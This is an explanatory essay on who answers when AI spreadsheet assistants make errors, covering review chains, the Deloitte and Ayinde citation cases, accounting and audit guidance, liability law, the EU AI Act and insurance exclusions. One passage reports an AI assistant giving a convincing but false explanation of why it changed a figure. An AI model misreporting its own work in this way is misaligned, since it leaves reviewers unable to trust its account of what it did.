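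Tom sat in on the negotiations and knows the new customers have three months to pay. But he gets a one-page summary that shows all customer payments on a single line, with a note that customers pay "on standard terms". He assumes Maya has checked the formulas, and replies "Looks good, thanks". Helen, the finance director, gets a chart and a draft letter to the bank saying the firm won't need an overdraft. She assumes two people have checked the numbers, and signs.

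Maya could see the mistake but didn't know enough to recognise it, and Tom knew enough but couldn't see it.

When the money runs out in March, the firm still has Tom's email, Helen's signature and a workbook with Maya's name on it. It may not have Maya's conversation with the assistant, because some products delete the conversation when the user closes the file. Without that record, Maya can't show that she never asked for one-month terms. Tom's email proves that he looked at something, but that may not have included the formulas.

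Three people approved the forecast, but that doesn't amount to three checks. Suppose Maya finds 20% of errors like this one, and Tom would find 60% if he read the formulas. If they miss errors independently, 32% get past both of them (0.8 × 0.4). If Tom reads only the summary and finds 10%, 72% get past them (0.8 × 0.9). Helen's signature doesn't lower that figure, because nothing in the letter would reveal the mistake. In Bishop and McDaid's calculation for groups of three students, by contrast, every student had worked through the workbook itself.

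Many people in finance think AI errors get past review. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports a survey by Macabacus, which sells software to finance teams, of its own users. In it, 62% of respondents believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. But 46% of those chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed", so the survey is a better measure of suspicion than of actual errors.

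The survey also found that 43% of analysts and associates said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of their seniors. Randall worries that reviewers will miss errors if they are less confident than the people who produced the work. The opposite seems true, since doubtful reviewers are more likely to look closely, but they can check little if they get only a one-page summary.

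### Who took the blame in real cases

The best-documented cases of AI errors at work involve invented citations rather than wrong formulas, possibly because anyone can look up a citation, while a wrong formula usually stays in a private workbook. The cases still show who is held responsible when several people have handled the same work.

In December 2024, an Australian government department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system behind its welfare compliance rules. The final report cited books and articles that don't exist. An academic noticed, and a journalist asked the department about the false citations in August 2025, according to correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025).

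Deloitte said in a letter, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released, that staff had used AI for two publishing tasks at the end of the project: shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations. They had given the AI a full list of sources, and everyone on the team had received training on the importance of checking AI output against source material. Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but not all.

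The timing probably made the errors harder to catch. An expert who approved the report's argument before the formatting job could not have found mistakes that the job introduced. The same could happen to a workbook if Maya asked the assistant to tidy it up after Tom approved it.

Six weeks later, Deloitte's account had changed. In a letter of apology, its chief executive took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both letters could be accurate if staff reviewed the output badly. But the first suggests that a sound process missed a few things, while in the second Deloitte admits that the process failed.

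The department demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original A$440,000 contract price, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte repaid it. HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company* reports that the partner in charge is leaving the firm. Neither the letters nor HRD's article identifies who typed the prompts, so they don't show whether any junior employee also faced consequences.

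The English High Court's judgment in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) gives a much fuller account of what happened to the junior people. A pupil barrister, who was still in training, had cited five non-existent cases in a claim about emergency housing. She denied knowingly using AI, and the court never established where the citations came from. Haringey Law Centre, the legal charity that had hired her for the case, didn't normally check the citations that barristers supplied.

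When the council asked for copies of the cases, a paralegal at the charity passed the requests on to the barrister, who eventually drafted a reply that treated the false citations as "cosmetic errors". The paralegal's supervisor, a solicitor, told her to change "I" to "we" and send it. She did, so the email appeared to be her own work. The High Court later found her blameless because notes of her calls and internal emails showed that she had followed instructions. Without those records, she might have taken the blame for a message that the barrister wrote and her supervisor approved.

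The barrister and the charity each had to pay the council £2,000, and the court referred the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators. It decided not to start contempt proceedings against the barrister, partly because she was "extremely junior" and apparently working beyond her competence. She said nobody had checked her written work in the second half of her training, though her chambers denied that she had lacked supervision. The court asked the regulator to look into her supervision as well.

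The same judgment covers a second case, in which a solicitor relied on legal research his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that don't exist. The client apologised and tried to absolve the solicitor. The judges still held the solicitor responsible, and called it "extraordinary" that a lawyer would rely on a client for legal research. At least in court, a professional who signs a non-expert's work can't shift responsibility for its errors back to the non-expert.

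Courts elsewhere have also penalised lawyers who submit false citations. Wilson (2026) reports that an Ontario lawyer was ordered to pay $31,150 after submitting AI-fabricated case law, much more than the £2,000 in each of the London orders.

A case in Beijing shows how an employer may try to blame an employee. Zhang Xiaojian of *Workers' Daily* (2026) reports that Ms Wu, who worked in an insurance company's legal department, processed internal documents with an outside AI tool that a manager had recommended. The company dismissed her for a serious breach of its information security rules. A court in Beijing's Chaoyang district ordered the company to keep her on and to pay her lost wages and the bonus and performance pay it owed her.

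Zhou Yuan, a law academic who discussed the case with *Workers' Daily*, pointed out that the company had no clear ban on such tools and had given no training on them, and that no confidential information had leaked. The case was about confidentiality, so it doesn't establish what would happen to an employee who missed a wrong formula. Zhou thinks an employee could lose their job for sending AI output to a client without reviewing it. But he says employers shouldn't leave employees alone to bear the risk created by gaps in the employers' own rules.

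Another academic, He Ping, told *Workers' Daily* that employees should get permission to use AI in a form they can keep, such as an email, and save any instructions and training notices. Such records would help Maya if Tom had told her to use the assistant, but they wouldn't show whether she had checked the forecast properly.

### What the professions require of the person who signs

Professional bodies mostly hold that existing duties already cover the use of AI. The Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies (CCAB) represents ICAEW and four other bodies in the UK and Ireland. CCAB's *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft for consultation, tells accountants that they can delegate tasks to an AI agent but remain responsible for the outcome. It classes pressure to meet a deadline with unchecked AI output as a threat to professional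 ethics. If safeguards can't reduce such a threat enough, the accountant has to decline or stop the work.

Helen could therefore be breaking her profession's rules if she gave Maya an afternoon to produce a forecast that takes a day to check. Review can also miss errors. CCAB used AI to help write the draft, and its ethics group and specialists from all five bodies checked the result, but the published version still has "took" for "tool" and "beach" for "breach". Those slips are harmless, and people rather than AI may have made them.

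International rules for accountants require more than a check. According to Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it*, accountants must be able to understand, explain and evaluate the technology they use, and may not rely on unexplained outputs. An accountant who can't explain how a formula works probably shouldn't sign a forecast that depends on it, even if the number looks right.

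The most detailed guidance on who should review AI output is *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council. It applies to audit firms, which check companies' accounts, so it wouldn't cover Helen's letter. It advises that reviewers need enough competence to identify likely faults in the output, including omissions, and that some tools call for a specialist. It also suggests that a reviewer may have to form an independent view to compare with the AI's.

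In one of its examples, an audit firm uses AI to summarise the minutes of a company's board meetings. The auditor still has to read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. The summary mainly helps by directing the auditor to the most relevant parts, a much smaller benefit than busy managers usually hope for.

For the cash forecast, the same approach would require Tom to write down when he expected the large customers to pay, then look for those dates in the model. He would find the error in a minute or two. Reading the summary more carefully would help him much less, because "standard terms" sounds fine.

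The FRC allows lighter review if a tool has performed well in tests and staff know how to use it. It suggests more review when users write their own prompts, because the firm can't test every prompt beforehand. People normally write their own prompts for spreadsheet assistants, so an assistant's average benchmark score should give a manager little reassurance.

Final responsibility does not shift when junior staff rely on AI-made analysis. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) says the audit firm and the partner in charge keep full responsibility for an audit's quality. Barristers in England and Wales can't excuse an error by blaming AI, according to the law firm Beale & Co's summary of their regulator's guidance. The US position is similar. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, makes the partner in charge responsible for supervising an audit. Under the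 American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), lawyers' existing duties to supervise their staff also apply to generative AI.

As well as addressing the people who sign, the High Court called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make sure everyone follows the rules on AI. It warned that courts would ask in future whether they had done so. It also concluded that publishing guidance isn't enough on its own, since plenty already existed when the false citations reached the court.

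These rules bind members of a profession and sometimes trainees. ICAEW's *Professional bodies issue AI advice to members* (2026) notes that the standards for tax work apply to students of the bodies as well as full members. If Maya is training as an accountant, she may have professional duties of her own. If she is an office administrator, she is bound only by her employer's rules, if it has any. In the Macabacus survey, 36% of people who used AI daily or weekly worked at firms with no guardrails for it.

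### Haven't juniors always made mistakes?

Offices reviewed the work of junior staff long before they had AI, because juniors make mistakes. The High Court said that a lawyer who relies on AI research has the same responsibility as one who relies on a trainee's work. Randall quotes a portfolio management firm that calls AI "a glorified intern" whose work somebody always has to go over.

Fortune's *Damn Excel* (2013) describes how Utah's education office underestimated how many students would enrol in the state's schools, leaving a $25 million budget shortfall. The head of the office blamed a spreadsheet formula that referred to the wrong place, and two senior finance officials had to resign. They would probably have had to resign even if an AI assistant had written the formula.

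Helen would have answered for a bad forecast that Maya built by hand, and she still answers for this one. That is a good reason to think AI has not made junior staff formally responsible for the firm's work. Maya's handmade forecast might also have contained more errors.

But review used to rely partly on the junior having done the work. If Maya had typed in the payment terms herself, Tom could have asked her why she chose one month, and she would have remembered the reason or realised she hadn't thought about it. Now she has to ask the assistant, which may give a convincing but false explanation, as Claude did when Grossman and Hsu asked why it had changed a figure. Managers also learn what each junior tends to get wrong, and they can tell where to look from a half-finished sheet or a nervous question, but an assistant's forecast looks just as tidy when the payment terms are wrong.

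An assistant can also let junior staff produce work faster than their seniors can review it. Suppose Maya needs a day to build a forecast by hand, and Tom needs an hour to review it. If she builds four a day with an assistant, he needs four hours a day to review them. If he still has only one hour, each forecast gets 15 minutes. In the Macabacus survey, 85% of respondents said they spent at least half an hour checking AI-made models and other content before it went to a client. Fifteen minutes is probably too little, and whether half an hour is enough depends on the model.

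Tom could use AI for some of the checking. ICAEW's *How to use Copilot to detect balance sheet errors* (2026) describes a Copilot agent that compared a company's balance sheet with its trial balance, a list of the balances in its accounts. The agent could identify errors and suggest corrections, and accountants then confirmed that it was right. This should save reviewers time, although Tom would still have to check that the agent had read the tab with the payment terms.

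The comparison with an intern also leaves out how Maya's own job has changed. When she built forecasts herself, Tom, her manager, reviewed them. Now the assistant writes the first version, and Maya is supposed to find its mistakes before Tom sees it. Firms normally give that job to someone with experience. Maya now shares a duty to check that used to be Tom's alone.

### Can people learn to check work they no longer do?

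Most of today's managers learned to check forecasts by building them and getting them wrong. Tom may ask about payment terms because he once forgot them himself. If AI assistants build the forecasts from now on, Maya may never make that mistake and so may not learn to look for it.

Some professional bodies share this worry. CCAB warns of a "dumbing down" of skills that could reduce accountants to "prompt engineers". The FRC lists the loss of human knowledge and expertise over time as a risk to audit firms but does not address it, because its guidance covers only the quality of particular audits. An audit firm could follow every recommendation on reviewing AI output and still not train the people who will need to review it in ten years.

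The evidence that juniors will lose these skills is suggestive at best. Using ChatGPT didn't turn BCG's consultants into experts, and the novices in the study by Ma and colleagues understood little of what their AI agent had made. But neither experiment followed people through years of training, as a study would have to do to settle the question.

The loss may also be smaller than it sounds. Professionals had only a slight advantage over students in the experiment by Galletta and colleagues, and a 14-percentage-point advantage in Bishop and McDaid's. If years of building spreadsheets add only that much, people who go without them might not be much worse at finding errors.

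But those experiments mostly tested whether people could find errors on a sheet in front of them. They are weaker evidence about whether people know what a cash forecast should contain. Maya didn't know that payment terms mattered, and a person could inspect many formulas without learning that.

An assistant could teach her some of this. If she asked which assumptions matter most in a cash forecast, it would probably mention when customers pay. Ian Schnoor of the Financial Modeling Institute says that an assistant will admit a mistake if the user knows how to challenge it. But ICAEW reports that he also expects people to need better Excel skills than they have now, and that he quotes a colleague who calls AI "a magnifier" of whatever skills a user already has. A junior may learn faster than Tom did if she asks good questions, but may learn very little if she only asks for finished forecasts.

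Junior staff may not understand generative AI well enough to teach their colleagues to use it safely. For *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI* (2024), Kellogg and colleagues interviewed 78 junior consultants who had recently used GPT-4 in an experiment. The juniors' ideas for managing the risks of generative AI often reflected a shallow understanding of what it could do. They also tended to suggest changing how people worked on a particular project, and seldom suggested changing the design of the AI system or how the whole firm used it.

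The interviews date from 2023, when hardly anyone had much experience with these models, and juniors today have probably used AI for years. Even if Maya were good at using an assistant, she would still have to learn from someone like Tom how long a building contractor takes to pay.

Employers have little immediate reason to make sure that she does. If Maya spends a day building a forecast that an assistant can produce in minutes, the firm loses a day of her work now, and any benefit comes years later, perhaps to a different employer. A firm that stops asking juniors to build forecasts may not notice what it has lost until Tom retires.

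## Who is legally liable when an AI-made spreadsheet causes a loss?

When a spreadsheet error costs a client money, the business that used the spreadsheet usually has to pay, even if an AI assistant wrote the formula. The business can seldom make its employee repay the loss. It is less certain whether it can recover anything from the AI vendor, because no court appears to have ruled on a vendor's liability for an AI assistant's spreadsheet error. The best guidance comes from general legal rules and a few older cases about ordinary software.

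Suppose Ruth keeps the books for a small shopfitting company and asks an assistant to price the refit of a café. The formula that adds up the labour stops too early and leaves out the electricians and plumbers, so the company quotes £80,000 for a job it should have priced at £120,000, including £10,000 profit. The café accepts. Halfway through, the company has spent £55,000, received £40,000 and run out of cash, so it stops work. The café pays another builder £75,000 for the second half, which would have cost £40,000 under the original quote, and loses £10,000 in profit because it opens a month late.

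The café has lost £45,000. The shopfitter has lost £15,000, and will have lost £60,000 if it has to compensate the café.

### Can the café recover from the shopfitter?

The café would almost certainly win. The shopfitter promised a finished café for £80,000 and didn't deliver one, which is a breach of contract whether or not anybody was careless. The café can normally claim the extra £35,000. It can also claim the lost profit if the shopfitter should have foreseen it and the contract doesn't exclude it. The law is broadly similar in England, the US and most EU countries.

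The shopfitter can't shift liability to the assistant, because an AI system isn't a legal person and nobody can sue it. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about a discount. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was about a company's own chatbot and doesn't show whether a company can recover its losses from the vendor that supplied one.

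The shopfitter is also usually bound by its price, even though the formula was wrong. English courts hold a business to its offer unless the customer knew, or perhaps should have known, that it was a mistake. US courts are more willing to release a contractor from a bid that contains a clerical error, but mainly if the contractor reports the error before the customer has relied on the price, and here the café had relied on it for half the job.

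Whether anyone checked the workbook matters more if the client has bought advice. Suppose the café had instead paid a consultant to estimate the cost of the refit. A consultant normally promises to use reasonable care and skill, so the café would have to show that a competent consultant would have avoided or caught the error.

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, published the statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce considers professionals likely to be negligent if they don't oversee an AI system's output. They should also understand the system well enough to use it for clients, and may breach their duty if they don't tell a client where they used it. In some circumstances, they could be negligent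 for not using AI when a competent colleague would have.

The statement doesn't bind the courts, and 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that few cases had reached them by July. But it is well established in English law that people must meet the standard of someone competent in the job they are doing, even if they are inexperienced. Being unable to read the formula would not be a defence for a consultant.

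People without a contract are in a much weaker position. If the café's coffee supplier loses a month of orders, its loss is purely financial, meaning it doesn't result from an injury or damage to the supplier's property. English law generally allows a negligence claim for such a loss only if the defendant took on responsibility towards the person who suffered it, and the shopfitter took on none towards the supplier. Most US states and Germany also restrict these claims, while French law has no general bar on them.

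### Can anyone recover from Ruth?

An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, under a rule called vicarious liability. The café therefore has little reason to sue Ruth, who probably has less money than her employer and made the café no personal promise.

English law has an exception. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), the Court of Appeal held an employed surveyor personally liable to a house buyer for a negligent valuation. His employer had gone bankrupt and no longer had insurance. He was a qualified professional who had signed the report, so he resembles an accountant who signs a client's forecast more than he resembles Ruth, whose name the café may never have seen.

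The shopfitter could in theory sue Ruth. Employees in England owe their employer reasonable care, and in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957) the House of Lords made a lorry driver reimburse his employer for an accident he had caused at work. Such claims are rare. The company would have to prove that Ruth was careless, and she could reply that it had asked her to price a job with a tool whose work she couldn't check. The company can't take the money from her wages unless her contract or an earlier written agreement allows it.

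Other countries protect employees more. German labour courts normally excuse slight negligence and divide the loss for ordinary negligence. French employers can recover only if the employee meant to harm them. In the US the rules vary by state, and California requires employers to cover losses that employees necessarily incur in doing their work.

A self-employed bookkeeper has none of this protection. If Ruth were a freelancer, her contract would require her to use reasonable care and skill, and the company could sue her for the full £60,000. She would then have to try to recover the money from the vendor. Of the non-expert users in this example, a freelance Ruth is the most likely to be legally liable for the assistant's mistake.

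### Can the shopfitter recover from the vendor?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes over AI. In an example from Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), a retailer loses millions because an AI system underestimates Christmas demand, and its claim would depend mainly on what the parties agreed about accuracy, testing and liability. A spreadsheet assistant's standard terms usually favour the vendor on all three, and may limit damages to a year's fees.

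An English court might not enforce that limit. When a business contracts on a vendor's written standard terms, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets the vendor limit its liability for breaking the contract only if the limit is reasonable.

A software supplier's liability cap failed the reasonableness test in *St Albans City and District Council v ICL* (1996). ICL's software overstated the council's population by 2,966, out of about 94,400. The council thought it had more taxpayers than it did, so it set a local tax too low. ICL's terms capped its liability at £100,000, but the trial judge found the cap unreasonable and awarded £1,314,846. The Court of Appeal agreed about the cap but took £484,000 and some interest off the damages, because the council had since recovered that money from its taxpayers.

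In its documents, ICL told the council to make sure that the programs were fit for its purposes, much as AI vendors now tell users to check. ICL also argued that the council should have noticed the error and rerun the figures. The judges disagreed because nothing had at first suggested that the total was wrong. When a later printout gave a different figure, a council employee queried it, and ICL promised to correct the error in a new release.

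The shopfitter would have a harder case than the council. ICL had agreed to supply software that would count people accurately, while AI vendors explicitly decline to promise accuracy. One of the judges, Sir Iain Glidewell, would have implied a promise that the program was reasonably fit for its purpose, but only if the contract had no term to the contrary. Even if a court implied that promise here, an assistant that writes 99 good formulas and one bad one might still be reasonably fit because, unlike ICL's defective program, it may be working as well as anyone expected.

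English courts have also become more willing to uphold limits on liability. SCL's *The Rebirth of Limited Liability Clauses* describes *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001) as a further move away from the "high-water mark" of *St Albans*. Watford had paid £104,596 for a business system that didn't work properly, but the Court of Appeal upheld the supplier's terms, partly because Watford used a similar exclusion in its own contracts.

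A small shopfitter that clicks "accept" has less bargaining power than Watford had. If a supplier caps its liability at a sum of money, the 1977 Act also requires courts to consider whether it had the resources to pay more and could have insured itself. A large AI vendor has the resources, but it could point to the low price and to the risk that one fault would cause losses for thousands of customers at once, a problem Clyde & Co also raises for insurers. A court could reasonably decide either way, and it might not apply the Act at all if the contract specifies another country's law.

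US courts are more likely to enforce the limit. The closest precedent to Ruth's mistake is *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000), a Washington State Supreme Court case. Mortenson, a construction company, used Timberline's software to price work on a Seattle medical centre. It won the job, then learned that its bid was about $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about a bug in the program, but its licence limited damages to the fee Mortenson had paid, and the court enforced that limit.

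Mortenson had to prove that the term was unconscionable, which is much harder than proving it was unreasonable. Earlier judges had described unconscionable terms as "monstrously harsh" or "shocking to the conscience", but this one was standard in the software industry. It didn't matter whether anybody at Mortenson had read it. Mortenson had also submitted the bid after seeing the same error message 19 times that day, a much clearer warning than Ruth got.

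One judge dissented because the parties had agreed on the purchase before the licence terms arrived with the software. That argument would seldom help today's subscribers, who normally must accept the terms before using an assistant. *Mortenson* binds only courts in Washington state, but it shows how hard it is for a US business to escape a limit it could have read.

The shopfitter could also argue that the vendor was negligent. In the taskforce's example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans, the developer may owe patients a duty of care if it should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. Spreadsheet assistants seem to fit this description, since vendors themselves warn that wrong answers can look right. But a missed tumour causes physical harm, whereas the shopfitter has only lost money. The shopfitter would therefore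 have to show that the vendor took on responsibility for the price, which a clear disclaimer makes difficult.

The shopfitter might have a better claim, for misrepresentation, if it had subscribed because a salesperson falsely said that the assistant priced building work accurately. A general promise that the product is easy for beginners is probably too vague to support that claim.

If the shopfitter established a claim, it would still have to prove what the error cost. English courts normally compare what happened with what would have happened without the mistake. If the café would have accepted the correct price, the shopfitter would have made £10,000 instead of losing £60,000, so the error cost it £70,000. If the café would have gone elsewhere, the error cost £60,000.

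Even if the vendor's cap on liability fails, its warnings to verify results could reduce the damages. Under English law, a court can cut an award when the claimant was partly at fault. A&O Shearman notes that this is more likely in commercial cases, for example when a user ignores a supplier's warnings. If a judge thought the shopfitter half to blame for not checking the labour total, damages of £60,000 would fall to £30,000.

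The outcome could depend on records. The shopfitter would need to show that the assistant wrote the faulty formula and that Ruth didn't change it afterwards. The taskforce thinks English judges could draw inferences in a claimant's favour if the defendant failed to keep relevant records, and that experts could rerun a system with different inputs. But a rerun may not reproduce the mistake, and the vendor may have replaced the model by the trial.

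### Are consumers better protected?

In the UK, a homeowner who hires the shopfitter for a new kitchen has stronger rights than the café. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to use reasonable care and skill when it provides a service to a consumer, and the business can't exclude that duty.

The same Act helps people who pay for an assistant for their own use. If a court treats the assistant as digital content, it must be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described, and the vendor can't use the contract to exclude those requirements. The contract's other terms must be fair. EU law also protects consumers against unfair standard terms. Protection for businesses varies between EU countries, but German courts, for example, can strike out unfair standard terms in contracts between businesses. US consumers mostly rely on the unconscionability rule and on state laws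 against deceptive selling.

None of this would necessarily protect Ruth if she used a personal subscription to price the refit. UK and EU law define consumers as people acting outside their trade or profession, and she was doing her job. So she could have agreed to a consumer contract that requires her to cover some of the vendor's losses, without having the legal protection that consumers get.

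### Would the EU's new product liability rules help?

The café has no contract with the vendor, so it might hope to use the EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which member states must write into their national law by 9 December 2026. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers will be liable for harm caused by defective products regardless of fault. The directive expressly covers software and AI, and manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract.

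The café would still get nothing. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and the café is a company. Even if its owner ran it as an individual, the claim would fail because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, but not damage to property used only for work or to data used for work.

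The directive would matter more if a hospital used an AI-made workbook to calculate doses and a patient received too much of a drug. The patient could claim against the vendor without proving negligence, but would still have to prove that the assistant was defective and caused the injury. A family might also recover the cost of restoring personal files that an assistant corrupted.

Member states are running late in writing the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that about a third of them had published draft bills. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on existing national law in the meantime. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service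 after 8 December 2026. An assistant launched earlier may be covered after a major update.

CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also adopt the directive. In the rest of the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers software only when it is part of a physical product. Clyde & Co says the Act may cover a smart fridge but is unlikely to cover a standalone AI system. The Law Commission announced in July 2025 that it would review how the Act treats pure software.

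### Does the EU AI Act require someone competent to check?

The EU AI Act requires organisations that use a "high-risk" AI system to assign someone with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it, which Ruth's company did not have. The system's provider must also design it so that people can oversee it effectively. But these duties don't apply to ordinary spreadsheet work. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly because they could affect people's safety or fundamental rights, so pricing a café refit doesn't qualify, even if a lot of money depends on it.

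A spreadsheet assistant might become high-risk if an employer used it to rank job applicants, a lender to score people's creditworthiness, or a school to grade exams. Much depends on the system's intended purpose. The Act's definition of this term, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, includes the uses in the provider's instructions and its "promotional or sales materials". A vendor could therefore make its assistant high-risk by advertising it for ranking applicants.

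If the vendor didn't intend that use, the duties can pass to the employer. Under the Act, a business that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's obligations. The original vendor then has to help, for example by explaining known limitations. But the July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirms that the vendor doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. It isn't obvious whether just asking an assistant to rank a column of applicants changes its intended purpose.

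The amendment also delays the high-risk rules. The rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

Another part of the Act does apply to the shopfitter if it is based in the EU. It originally required companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who used AI had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use it in an informed way. Since July, companies only have to take measures to "support the development" of that literacy. They must still consider what each person already knows and how they will use the system, but they needn't guarantee any particular level of literacy. EU legislators wanted to reduce the burden on small businesses, which are the least likely to employ someone who can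 check Ruth's formula.

A short course on AI might satisfy this duty without teaching Ruth how to check a labour total. Even if the company did nothing, the Act wouldn't itself give the café a right to compensation.

### Who answers for the company's accounts?

If the shopfitter also uses Ruth's workbook to value unfinished jobs at the end of the year, the café refit will appear profitable when it is heading for a £30,000 loss. The company's accounts may then be wrong.

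Directors are legally responsible for their company's accounts. In the UK, they may not approve the accounts unless they are satisfied that these give a true and fair view of the company's finances. A director commits an offence if they know that the accounts break the rules, or are reckless about whether they do, and don't take reasonable steps to prevent their approval. In the EU, the people responsible at a listed company must state that, to the best of their knowledge, its financial statements give a true and fair view.

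The US has stricter rules for public companies. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer must each certify every annual and quarterly report. They must also certify that they are responsible for, and have evaluated, the company's internal controls, which are the procedures meant to prevent and catch errors. An executive who knowingly makes a false certification faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if it is wilful.

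An honest mistake in a formula wouldn't make an executive a criminal. But executives who let staff put AI-made figures into the accounts with no procedure for checking them may be unable to certify their controls truthfully. These laws give executives a personal reason to find someone who can check the workbook, a reason the owner of a small private company in the US doesn't have.

### Will insurance cover the loss?

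Who bears the loss may depend on insurance, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) tells policyholders to expect potentially widespread adoption. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that covers any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code. That would almost certainly include a spreadsheet assistant.

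These exclusions are of limited importance to the shopfitter because general liability policies mainly cover injuries and damage to property. The shopfitter needs professional indemnity insurance, known in the US as errors and omissions cover, which pays when a business's mistake costs a client money. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan report that the insurer Berkley has applied an "absolute" AI exclusion to its errors and omissions policies and to its policies protecting directors and officers. A policy with such an exclusion doesn't cover any claim involving the use of AI.

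This could leave a business worse off for using an assistant, even if the assistant made fewer mistakes. A policy with this exclusion might have paid if Ruth had written the faulty formula herself, but it would pay nothing for the same error in a formula the assistant wrote. Not every insurer will follow Berkley, and Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a prediction that some may cover AI risks for an extra premium.

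Professional indemnity insurance also mainly covers claims by other people, so it wouldn't normally repay the £15,000 the shopfitter lost by underpricing the job. A small building business may not have such a policy. The shopfitter has run out of cash, so without insurance the café could win £45,000 in court and collect very little of it.

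## Is it fair to hold the user responsible?

A court can make someone pay for an error without deciding that they deserve blame. The shopfitter broke its promise to the café, so it owes the café money even if nobody at the shopfitter was careless. Blaming someone means criticising them, so it needs a stronger justification. Philosophers usually require that the person had enough control over what happened and that they knew, or should have known, about the risk.

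### Three users with the same error

Suppose three people at three charities each ask an assistant for next year's staffing budget. Each time, the assistant's formula finds no pension rate for staff hired since April and counts their pension contributions as zero. Each budget is £30,000 too low, and each charity hires someone it can't afford.

It is fair to blame Owen, though only for carelessness. He didn't read the assistant's summary, which specifically warned of six employees with no pension rate and included a request for him to supply one. He would have known about the problem if he had read three lines, and he could have fixed it in a minute.

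Grace got no such warning. She spent two hours comparing salaries with the payroll, adding up the totals by hand and looking at last year's budget, and everything seemed fine. But she couldn't read the formula. Being able to edit any cell in the workbook didn't help, because she couldn't tell which one was wrong. She knew that assistants make mistakes, but that risk applies to every budget she makes with one. It would be unfair to blame her for missing the error.

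It might still be fair to blame Grace for an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame them for choosing to drive. If Grace knew that she couldn't read the formula and that the charity would hire someone based on its result, she could have asked an accountant to check it or told the trustees that nobody had checked the formulas. Whether it is fair to blame her for not doing so depends on whether she realised what her checks had left out. After two hours in which every check passed, she might reasonably have thought she had finished.

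Leila could read the formula and would have found the error in about an hour. But her employer requires staff to use the assistant and gave her 12 budgets to finish that afternoon. She knew the risk and had no time to check, so most of the blame belongs to whoever set the deadline. She could still have said that the budgets were unchecked. If she didn't, she deserves some blame, though less if speaking up would have put her job at risk.

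### The moral crumple zone

If the trustees blame Grace anyway, she becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of an important water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but so had the people who designed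 the control room, and managers had ignored problems with the plant's filters.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The plane crashed into the Atlantic less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the automation. French investigators listed training and the aircraft's feedback among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the crew.

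Elish points out that an autopilot is working correctly under the certification rules as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. Similarly, vendors say that their spreadsheet assistants sometimes write wrong formulas, so an assistant that writes one is behaving as described, and the only visible failure is that the user didn't catch it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes the same argument about a nurse who is assigned to review a medical chatbot's advice and gets the blame when it recommends a dangerous drug.

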